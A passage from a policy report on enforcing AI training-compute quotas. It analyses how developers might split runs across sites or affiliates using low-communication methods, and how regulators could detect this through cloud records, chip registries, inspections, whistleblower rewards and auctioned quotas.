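For 10,000 sites, k is about 4.4, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. Nobody has tested anywhere near that many sites. The penalty seems smaller for larger models, which would make the estimate too high, but the four-copy results stopped improving between 2.4 and 10 billion weights.

Training one model across a handful of sites loses a modest amount of compute. Suppose the three affiliates in the running example each use 10^26 FLOP to train a shared model. By Epoch AI's rule, their effective compute falls by a factor of about 1.24, so the result matches a single run of about 2.4×10^26 FLOP. The term L in the inequality for when splitting is worthwhile is therefore small. With 29,000 H100s each, the affiliates finish in about 100 days, compared with about 190 for training separate experts and 300 for passing one checkpoint along, so training together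 is the fastest way for them to pool their quotas. The rule on joint runs would count the full 3×10^26 FLOP against each affiliate's quota, provided the regulator knows that they are training the same model.

The same estimate applies to the earlier example of a gap in BIS's threshold for rented compute, a company that rents 700 H100s from each of eleven cloud providers. If the company trained one model across all eleven sites, its 9.7×10^25 FLOP a year would do the work of about 6×10^25 FLOP at a single site, a reduction by a factor of about 1.6. Distance between sites therefore doesn't by itself prevent customers from splitting a large training run among providers.

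The regulator should refuse if a licensee asks for a discount on the compute it wastes by training across distant sites. The only way to measure the waste properly is to train the same model again in one place, and a discount would reward developers for choosing the arrangement that is hardest to inspect.

### The record so far

DiLoCo's early tests, including a follow-up by the company Prime Intellect, used models with up to 1.1 billion weights. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, over the internet. The run used about 6×10^22 FLOP on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. It spent about 82% of its time computing and the rest exchanging updates. Epoch AI judged INTELLECT-1 about as capable as a much smaller model from the same period that was trained with a similar amount of compute.

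*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of the same name, which has 72.7 billion weights and took about 4.8×10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable chips could join and receive rewards for useful updates through a blockchain. At least 70 participants took part over the course of the run, with no more than 20 contributing to any one round. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

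The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models used different data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and better data may account for some of Covenant's gains.

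Covenant-72B's compute total depends on the counting method. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but the system used only 16.9 of them, rejecting some as poor or possibly copied. The figure of 4.8×10^23 is calculated from the size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on, so it leaves out the rejected work. A regulator that measured chip use would count that work too, for a total of about 7×10^23 if all the participants did the same amount of computation.

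In earlier forms of DiLoCo, the sites still had to wait for one another, so one failure could hold up the whole run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes the latest version, in which a central program combines updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. A group that fails can drop out and rejoin later.

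*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a Google team trained models of up to 9 billion weights on eight groups of chips, and that the models scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system kept 88% of the capacity doing useful work, against 58% for a conventional method that can also continue without the failed chips. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. The paper also reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

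This flexibility makes compute harder to account for even when a developer declares everything. In one set of tests, the number of groups rose from four to as many as sixteen for parts of a run and then fell again. The total compute stayed the same, but the run with the most extra chips finished in 62% of the time. A list of sites filed before such a run would be out of date within days, so a regulator should also ask for a final list with dates. The software counts the steps and text each group has processed so that it can weight their updates. An auditor could compare those counts with the chip records from each site.

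As of May 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest published run using a DiLoCo-type method, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Other work that year tested new methods at much smaller scales. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* covers models of up to about a billion weights, and *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports small tests in which each machine trains only one block of a model.

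Training Covenant-72B used about half a percent of the 10^26 FLOP quota in the running example. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest pooled runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

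A quota fixed at 10^26 FLOP is easier to reach than a frontier that keeps moving. If pooled runs grew 20-fold a year, they would go from the size of Covenant-72B to 10^26 FLOP in less than two years. It is unclear whether pools can find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could at its peak have done about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware of that value could train a model with about 3×10^27 FLOP. These two figures differ by a factor of more than 100. Epoch AI doesn't expect pooled runs to reach the frontier this decade, but they might still pass a fixed quota before then.

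### The treaty limits that Rahman tested

The strictest detailed proposal for limiting training compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the quota in the running example, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Fine-tuning would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

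The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the useful speed assumed throughout this report, they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single unmonitored cluster poses little threat to the ban. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so enforcing the lower threshold depends much more on honesty. Low-communication training does threaten the ban, because it lets many small clusters work on the same model.

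Rahman, who also works at MIRI, estimated what that would cost, assuming a well-funded developer keeps every site below the 16-chip limit, has only ordinary internet connections and can take about two years. Rahman's model subtracts the compute lost because the sites exchange updates rarely, compress them and train copies that drift apart. Drift usually causes the largest loss, and in the worst cases leaves only about 15% of the compute useful.

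The model also accounts for each site's limited memory. Small sites can hold only a fairly small AI model, so a developer with a lot of compute ends up training that model far longer than is efficient. The last column of the table shows the compute needed to train an equally good model in a single data centre if the developer could choose the most efficient size.

| Threshold passed | Example of a rule that uses it | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute spent centrally |
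|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | $1.6 million | 1.3×10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | European AI Act | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

From the top row to the bottom, the threshold rises 100-fold and the cost rises about 2,400-fold, but the equivalent compute rises only 16-fold. A single site with about 4,000 H100s could do the same 10^26 FLOP in two years. At the prices Rahman uses, the chips, servers and networking would cost about $200 million. Staying below the limit on unmonitored chips would cost about 19 times as much in hardware and produce a much weaker model.

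The table doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as current frontier models, at least for the 2026 frontier. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained with an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, the same as the equivalent compute in the last row. A developer using 2026 methods would get a much better model than GPT-4 from that amount, but a competitor with a large data centre could use the same methods with far more compute.

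#### How far to trust the estimate

Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the extrapolations mostly cautious, and Covenant-72B's results were better than the original assumptions. But Rahman warns that the figures become very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP, and that the true loss of quality could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

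Other assumptions favour the developer. Rahman assumes that the developer has enough good text to train without repeating any, which means tens of trillions of tokens at 10^26 FLOP, and that every site finishes its work on time. The developer must also be willing to keep a secret operation going for years. The $3.8 billion figure therefore gives a rough idea of the cost and would be a poor basis for setting a fine.

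The cost also depends heavily on the 16-chip limit. Rahman finds that it rises much less steeply if sites can be larger. If a quota law required registration only above 750 H100s, about BIS's threshold for rented compute, unregistered sites could be almost 50 times the size Rahman studied. The developer would then need far fewer copies and could train a larger model, so the $3.8 billion figure would no longer apply.

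The licensee in the running example also differs from the developer in Rahman's model, which hides all of its training, because the licensee would have to hide only the 2×10^26 FLOP above its quota. That is still twice the largest amount in the table, and the cost is already rising steeply at that point. But Epoch AI's figures imply that a gigawatt-scale AI site costs around $30 billion, so several billion dollars might not deter the richest developers. The risk of discovery might deter them more, since a large hidden operation needs many sites and many people.

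### Does distributed training defeat compute rules?

The policy writer Dean Ball made an early version of the pessimistic case after the governor of California vetoed SB 1047. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he considers rules that would require data centres to identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute. He argues that if the threshold is published, anyone who wants to avoid identification will know exactly how small to make each piece of a training run. He also expects multi-site training to improve, because almost everyone in AI would benefit. Large companies need to spread their demand for electricity, academics want to share chips, and Chinese laboratories have to work around export controls.

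Ball thought it unlikely that millions of home computers would ever train a frontier model, and he didn't know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip. Later work has done both at small scale. Covenant-72B combined machines from dozens of participants, and the Google team mixed two generations of its own chips without making the model worse. These results favour his argument, but a run that used half a percent of a 10^26 quota doesn't settle it.

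Other researchers consider the threat limited for now. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz called the fears overstated in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for frontier models, even if it is spread over many sites. A government can follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who rents large amounts from them. According to the article, secret sites would still be large, and connecting them would require conspicuous fibre-optic construction.

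The argument about fibre has weakened since then. Google trained its 12-billion-weight model over ordinary links between data centres, and Covenant-72B was trained over the public internet. The article also cites Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. Epoch AI later judged that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, and that gathering enough chips is harder.

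The argument about ownership has held up better, and it suits a quota well because a quota applies to the few companies that own most of the chips. But those companies also have the most to gain from exceeding it. They already have many chips serving customers, so they could misreport what some of their declared sites were doing instead of building secret ones.

The regulator's records would also have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI estimated that the world had 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips at the end of 2025. Using a full 10^26 quota in 100 days takes 29,000, or about 0.2% of that stock, so a register that covered 99% of the world's chips could still leave out enough for several such runs.

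Kryś and colleagues expect limits on chips to remain useful, because low-communication training changes where developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. Large companies will also probably keep their lead, since they can adopt any improvement that smaller ones discover. But Kryś and colleagues consider it "significantly more feasible than before" to split a run among several cloud providers at the same time, though they don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

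Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of rule. Ball's objection is strongest against thresholds that apply to one site or one provider, since a developer can stay below each of them. It is weaker against a quota that adds up all the compute behind a model. Heim and Pilz give good reasons to think a government could list the companies that matter, but a quota regulator also needs to know how those companies use their chips. A law that counts compute by model and by developer therefore meets Ball's objection in principle, but the optimists are right in practice only if the regulator has reliable evidence about chip use.

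Reinforcement learning could make that evidence harder to interpret, as Transformer warned. Most of the work is running the model to produce attempts at tasks, which needs far less communication than pre-training. The sites producing the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they need new weights only occasionally. To train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, Prime Intellect generated attempts on more than 800 machines, which together used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. The counting methods compared earlier all include this work, but an auditor has to recognise it first, and at each site it looks much like ordinary inference.

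## Detecting splits that nobody declares

A regulator can count a split training run against the right quota only if somebody notices that the parts belong together. If the developer rents its chips, cloud providers hold most of the evidence, because they record each customer's use for billing. No outside company keeps such records for chips the developer owns, so the regulator needs other sources.

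### What cloud records show

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told the US Commerce Department that providers can use this information to calculate the most FLOP a customer could have used, without reading its code or data. Few customers spend close to the $350 million or more that Heim and Egan estimated it would cost to rent the chips for 10^26 FLOP, at $5 per H100-hour.

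A customer's total compute use doesn't show what the compute was for, but Heim and Egan list some signs that help distinguish training from inference. Training uses a large block of chips with fast links between them, and little data enters or leaves the cluster. Inference needs fast links only within small groups of chips. It sends a steady flow of text to many internet addresses, and demand tends to dip at night.

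Software can learn to recognise these patterns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers trained on records such as those of an MIT computing centre identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That accuracy applies where customers cooperate, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads its training over several providers.

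### Adding up one customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist propose a method that doesn't need precise classification. The provider compares each job's total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers with a threshold for each. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds only one or two is "potentially training". The provider excludes only the jobs that fall below all three.

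Where the legal limit is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24, because each part of a split run may be much smaller than the whole. They argue that disguising a training job can only add activity to it, since the job still needs the same computation, speed and bandwidth.

The provider then adds up the compute used by the customer's flagged jobs over every possible period, combining simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, as well as jobs that run one after another. If the total passes the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, the provider refers the customer to an inspector.

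Suppose the licensee in the running example rents its chips from one provider and runs the four training stages described earlier as separate jobs. Each job uses 0.75×10^26 FLOP, which is below the limit but 75 times the level at which the provider flags a job. The first two jobs add up to 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Customers have to reserve this much hardware in advance, and the method covers planned jobs as well as running ones, so the provider could alert the regulator when the licensee books the second job.

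The licensee would trip the speed test even sooner. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold so that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Doing 10^26 FLOP in three years takes about 2,600 H100s at the useful speed assumed earlier, and the licensee has 29,000. But a licensee that spreads its lawful yearly quota evenly over twelve months needs 7,900. A quota regulator would have to raise the threshold to about 7,900 chips, or the provider would report every licensee that used more than a third of its allowance.

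#### How much data exchange is suspicious

If the developer instead runs three jobs of 10^26 FLOP side by side at different sites, the provider has to notice that they exchange updates. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

Whether a traffic threshold catches a split run can depend on how many orders of magnitude it is below the traffic of ordinary training. In Epoch AI's example of a model with 671 billion weights, each site would send about 630,000 terabytes over an ordinary training run. With Covenant-72B's savings, each would send about 140 terabytes. A threshold a thousand times below the ordinary figure, or 630 terabytes, would miss that traffic, while one ten thousand times below it, or 63 terabytes, would catch it.

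Seferis and Fist also suggest a simpler sign. A training job normally exchanges almost no data with computers outside its data centre, so one that exchanges more is suspicious, whatever the amount. This sign is less reliable than it was, because large companies now openly train across several of their own data centres. It would still give the provider a reason to ask the customer what the computers at the other end of the connection are doing.

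### Testing the assumptions

Seferis and Fist argue that detection should work if certain assumptions hold, but they report no trial on real cloud records. Several of those assumptions are weaker under a quota than under the reporting thresholds they had in mind.

They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. That may be true of a whole run, but a developer that splits its run needs only providers that can each host part of it. Heim and Egan cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, though only a minority of them held AI chips. The customer in the earlier example, with 700 H100s at each of eleven operators, would have used more than ten providers. A reporting duty therefore has to cover fairly small providers.

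The method also adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on the provider knowing who each customer is. It would miss the three affiliates in the running example if each rented chips under its own name. Seferis and Fist consider names, billing addresses, payment cards and internet addresses sufficient, though these only identify whoever opened the account. Heim and Egan would also have the provider ask for the company's beneficial owners and key personnel, as banks do in know-your-customer checks. A quota regulator could also give each group of affiliates one identification number, which every member must quote when it rents chips.

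A regulator that received reports from all providers could also find affiliates that the share registers miss. Seferis and Fist look for data exchange only among one customer's jobs, but the regulator could run the same test across customers. If training jobs on two supposedly unrelated accounts exchange updates for weeks, the regulator can treat them as one run until the companies explain the exchange. This test wouldn't reveal that one company had passed a checkpoint to the next, because that takes only a single transfer, perhaps two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights. To detect that, the regulator needs the checkpoint records described earlier.

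#### When providers should start reporting

Providers would have to share what they know, and the level at which they start reporting determines how much compute a customer can split among them without being reported. Heim and Egan propose warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a threshold. With a quota of 10^26 FLOP, a customer could use 49% of it at each of three providers, 1.47×10^26 FLOP in total, without triggering a warning. If providers reported every customer from 10^24 FLOP, a customer who stayed below that level at ten providers could use at most 10^25 FLOP in total, a tenth of its quota.

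Rival providers that swap customer lists might breach antitrust law. Heim and Egan suggest either one-way reports to the government or private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Since a quota regulator needs the totals anyway, one-way reports are the simpler choice.

#### How long a developer will wait

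Seferis and Fist assume that developers want a new model within about 18 months. They count the method as a success if evasion takes three years or more, because by then the resulting model will be behind the frontier. A quota slows the frontier, which makes waiting more attractive.

Rahman uses a formula that helps here. If a run lasts too long, a rival that starts later with better chips, better software and more money will overtake it. The longest run worth attempting is roughly

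T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where g_H, g_S and g_I are the growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Today's factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 give about four and a half months. Under the strict treaty that Rahman studied, growth might slow to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives about two years. A national quota would probably slow progress less than that treaty, so a three-year standard still leaves some margin.

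#### Chips that the developer owns

The most serious gap concerns chips that developers own. Ansari notes that cloud records don't cover a company's own hardware, and many of the largest AI developers run their own data centres. Some of them are also major cloud providers, so they would be reporting on themselves.

The regulator could still do the same sum using a licensee's internal job logs, but it would have to check the logs against something the licensee doesn't control. An outside evaluator with employee-like access, which Amodei proposed for other purposes, could compare the logs with what the research teams say they are running.

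#### Parts that train almost independently

Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if the parts of a run can be trained with almost no communication between them, for instance as separate experts that the developer joins at the end. The merging experiments don't show that a developer could match a single large run this way.

Seferis and Fist's evidence on multi-site training is also dated, because it predates runs such as Covenant-72B. Even so, that run's regular exchanges would still have produced traffic that a provider could detect. They recommend that governments follow the research closely, and they acknowledge that checks built into the chips may eventually become necessary.

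### Why an internet monitor sees less than a cloud provider

Seferis and Fist expect data exchange to reveal split runs, while Rahman rates internet traffic monitoring as "very low" in effectiveness against both companies and states. Both views can be right because they concern different observers.

Rahman's hidden 16-chip sites each use less than 40 megabits a second, about what an average American household can upload. The traffic is encrypted, so an internet company carrying it sees an ordinary amount of unreadable data, as it would from many other customers, and can't tell what machines are in the building.

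A cloud provider sees the same traffic and also knows, for example, that it comes from, say, 700 chips that have been running at full load for a month on a job for a named customer, with heavy communication between the servers. The jobs Seferis and Fist have in mind are also far larger, since each would be a sizeable part of a frontier run.

A regulator should therefore ask whoever operates the chips for information rather than spend money monitoring networks. Unreported sites need a different approach, starting with the chips themselves.

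### Chip registries and location checks

In a chip registry, each AI chip has a unique identifier, and owners must report acquiring, transferring or scrapping one. Ansari considers this workable because few factories make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen for the relevant generations in 2023), so officials can record each chip when it leaves the factory. Rahman thinks a registry works especially well against multi-site training, which wastes computation and so needs more chips than an ordinary run.

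A registry that covers 99% of the world's chips could still miss enough chips to supply a full quota of compute. But a quota regulator cares most about the chips that its few dozen licensees could use. Reconciling each licensee's purchases with the chipmakers' sales records would be much easier than finding every chip.

Location checks help to keep a registry honest. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

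distance ≤ speed of light × reply time / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested.

One study that Ansari cites put the cost of a software version with several dozen servers at under $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, is more cautious, judging the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It concludes that location checks would mainly generate leads for inspectors and make smuggling more expensive. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, and that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

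These checks suit export control better than quotas. A reply time can show that a chip is not in China, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or a warehouse 50 km away, or what it is computing. The regulator would gain more from looking for missing replies. As Rahman points out, it is a warning sign if thousands of chips registered to one licensee stop replying.

### Chips that need permission to run

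Some researchers want to build enforcement into the chips. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, each chip has a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it, and the chip then drops to 1% of its normal speed. Under another, a chip has fast connections only to a fixed group of approved chips.

The two reviews disagree about the fixed group. Rahman expects it to block the exchanges that multi-site training depends on, while Ansari cites researchers who doubt its long-term value because newer methods need little bandwidth. The doubts seem better founded, because Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections.

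A licence could also carry a budget of operations. Dividing 10^26 FLOP among the running example's 29,000 H100s gives about 3.4×10^21 per chip. A meter on each chip would count down from that figure and stop the chip when the budget ran out, after about 100 days, but the chip would then stop serving customers too. If the regulator added enough operations to cover inference, the developer could use them for training. The meter would therefore have to distinguish training from inference, which is the same classification problem that cloud providers face.

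None of this is close to ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and their readings can be tampered with. Chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper meter, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in early 2027, a regulator could start relying on the meter between mid-2032 and 2035. Rahman adds that most older chips can't be retrofitted with these features, so they would stay outside the system for as long as they remain useful.

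Proof of training would let an inspector check a declared run directly. The developer saves snapshots of the weights and a record of the data used between them. The inspector then reruns a few randomly chosen segments and checks that each produces the next snapshot. Ansari classes this technique as still needing research. Even if it worked, it would confirm only declared runs.

### Registering sites by memory as well as speed

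MIRI's proposed treaty originally measured its 16-chip limit by speed alone. Rahman found that this measure left out memory, which limits the size of the model a site can train. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s, for example, fall just under the speed limit but hold 4,000 gigabytes, while sixteen H100s hold 1,280. A site with the A100s can therefore train a much larger and better model than one with the H100s, without registering.

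In April 2026 MIRI amended its definition so that a site must register if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Rahman estimates that this cuts the largest model that one unregistered site can train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

Estimates of the added cost differ. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published before the full paper, claimed that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, whereas Rahman's paper gives an increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The 50% figure is more specific and is published with the model used to calculate it.

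Memory would matter much less under a quota with a higher registration threshold. A site with 750 H100s, roughly BIS's figure for rented compute, has 60,000 gigabytes of memory. By the same ratio of memory to weights, it could train a model with more than 4 trillion weights, several times larger than DeepSeek-V3. A memory test at that level would hardly restrict anyone. The test makes sense only if the regulator also registers very small sites, which few governments would do for the sake of a quota.

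### Insiders, inspectors and accounts

Rahman considers whistleblower programmes among the strongest checks against private companies. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP on 16-chip sites would need about 4,700 of them, and technicians would have to install and repair the machines at each. If each insider has a small chance p of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of n insiders reports is

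1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that any one insider talks, is 1%, the chance that somebody talks is 99% with 500 insiders and 18% with 20. The 18% figure may be closer for a licensee that misreports what a declared data centre is doing, because misreporting needs no secret sites and perhaps only a small team would know.

Rewards for whistleblowers could raise p. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. A quota law could offer them for reporting undeclared training.

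Surprise inspections are less powerful alone, and Rahman rates them only "medium", but they turn suspicion into evidence. An arms control treaty set a precedent by allowing the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year. Finding one hidden site can lead inspectors to others. Newer training software keeps running when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspecting all the suspected sites at the same time.

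Inspections of declared sites depend partly on chance. If two of a licensee's 40 data centres are misreporting and officials visit ten at random, they have a 44% chance of visiting at least one of the two. Officials also have to arrive unannounced. Rehman (2026) makes this point about an American bill that mentions only "periodic" audits, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described layperson. Advance notice is a bigger problem for enforcing a quota than for catching smuggling, since changing what a chip is computing takes far less time than moving it.

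The last check Rahman recommends is financial investigation. Doing an extra 2×10^26 FLOP in 100 days on newly bought hardware would take about 58,000 H100s, costing roughly $2.9 billion at the prices Rahman uses. Spending on that scale shows up in company accounts, bank records and suppliers' invoices. Again, this check works best against a developer that buys chips in secret. A developer that moves chips it already owns from serving customers to training leaves no purchase to trace, although its revenue might fall short of what its declared inference should have earned.

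### False alarms and privacy

Seferis and Fist prefer false alarms to missed runs because few companies can pay for frontier training, so few would face unnecessary inspections. A yearly quota also limits the number of possible suspects. A customer has to keep about 7,900 H100s busy all year to pass 10^26 FLOP, and the world's stock at the end of 2025 was enough for at most about 2,000 such customers. The real number would be far smaller, because a few companies own most of the chips.

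But many of those customers would be innocent. A company that answers users' questions on 100,000 H100s does about 1.3×10^27 FLOP a year, and the method would flag it for inspection for that alone. Seferis and Fist also count the operations that the chips could theoretically do. A licensee whose chips run at 40% of their peak speed, as in the running example, would therefore appear to have used its whole quota when it had used only 4×10^25 FLOP. The provider should use measured utilisation where it has that data.

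Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when few jobs are illegal. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training, and the classifier labels 95% of each kind correctly. It catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 innocent jobs, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false. Power monitoring has the same problem, because climate models and molecular simulations also keep chips busy for weeks. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring misclassifies such work as AI training.

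The regulator should therefore not decide anything about a customer's quota from an alarm alone. It could first ask the customer to explain the job, then request the logs, and send inspectors only if the logs don't settle the matter.

The strength of the privacy objections depends on the detection method. Billing data and cluster-level measurements don't expose a customer's code or users, so Heim and Egan recommend relying on them. Some providers now sell services that technically prevent them from seeing inside a customer's work. Requiring them to give this up would drive customers elsewhere and do little to help enforce a quota based only on total compute.

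Commercial secrecy is harder to protect. Rivals who see a report that a laboratory has just started using 50,000 chips can work out when to expect a new model, and some of the providers filing such reports are themselves rivals of the laboratory. The regulator can't prevent a provider from knowing what its own customers do, but it can withhold other providers' reports from it.

Remote licensing faces a larger political objection. If an American agency had to renew the licence of every advanced chip, it could switch off data centres in other countries. Ansari expects governments that import chips to resist this. Ansari also reports warnings that officials could abuse chip registries and that established companies could turn the rules against smaller rivals.

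### What is in use and what is only proposed

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence was the most advanced location system in use by early December 2026. It covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is probably under 1% of the world's AI chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays.

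On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Its stated aim is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also inspect chips after delivery, but TechRadar reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate. Because Nvidia sells the chips, it also has an interest in not finding problems, which is one reason CSET prefers an independent operator.

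Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since claimed that Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it.

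The last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include the bill in the annual defence package, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package.

The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would give a quota regulator no information about data centres in the United States, where most of the likely licensees are based. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and lets the department accept periodic audits instead of electronic checks.

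The table lists these checks with their ratings from the two reviews. Rahman's ratings are judgements about private evaders, not measurements. Ansari's ratings show how close each check is to being used.

| Check | Rahman: effectiveness | Ansari: readiness | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | No rating | Deployable now | Providers keep them for their own purposes |
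| Know-your-customer checks | No rating | Near-term | BIS's remote-access rule expects them for restricted foreign users |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Near-term | Nvidia's tool covers some chips |
| Chip licences that expire | No separate rating | Needs research | Proposal |
| Registration by memory | Medium | No rating | Proposal |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | No rating | Senate-passed bill on chip exports |
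| Surprise inspections | Medium | Deployable now | Nvidia and BIS inspect some exported chips |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | No rating | Rahman advises against it |

Almost everything in the last column concerns chips that leave the United States. A quota regulator could start with the tools that need no new technology: providers' records, unannounced visits and rewards for insiders. It would still need a law to reach developers' own data centres, because American rules on remote access and exports give officials no reason to look inside them.

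## Choosing a cap that splitting does little to defeat

Auditors will miss some split runs, so a legislature should consider how much a developer gains from each one they miss, which depends largely on the form of the cap. A hidden affiliate can give a developer a whole extra quota under one form and almost nothing under another.

### Free quotas and auctioned quotas

An equal free quota for every licence rewards splitting more than any other cap does, because each extra licence brings another full quota. This also raises the industry's total quota, which is 3×10^27 FLOP a year for 30 licensees with 10^26 each.

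The regulator could instead fix the total at 3×10^27 FLOP and sell it at auction. If the price settles at $300 million per 10^26 FLOP, a developer that wants 3×10^26 pays $900 million whether it bids under one name or three. Shell companies would add to its costs without raising the total. The European Union attracted thousands of refrigerant importers by giving quota away, and an auction would have removed most of that incentive.

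An auction lets the richest developers buy most of the quota, perhaps partly to keep it from rivals. A legislature would probably limit each buyer to a share of the total, say 5%, which is 1.5×10^26 FLOP here. The developer would then need two accounts to buy its 3×10^26 FLOP, so the ownership tests would matter again. But a missed affiliate does much less harm because, as in fishing, it takes compute from other licensees without raising the total.

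Start-ups would struggle to pay auction prices, so the regulator might set aside part of the total as the reserve for newcomers suggested earlier. An auction also doesn't stop independent buyers from pooling the compute they bought, so a legislature that cares about the size of models still needs to limit the total compute used over each model's history.

### One total for each corporate group

A cap on a corporate group's total compute use removes the advantage of splitting a training run within the group, whether by stage, model or site, provided the regulator knows which companies belong to the group.

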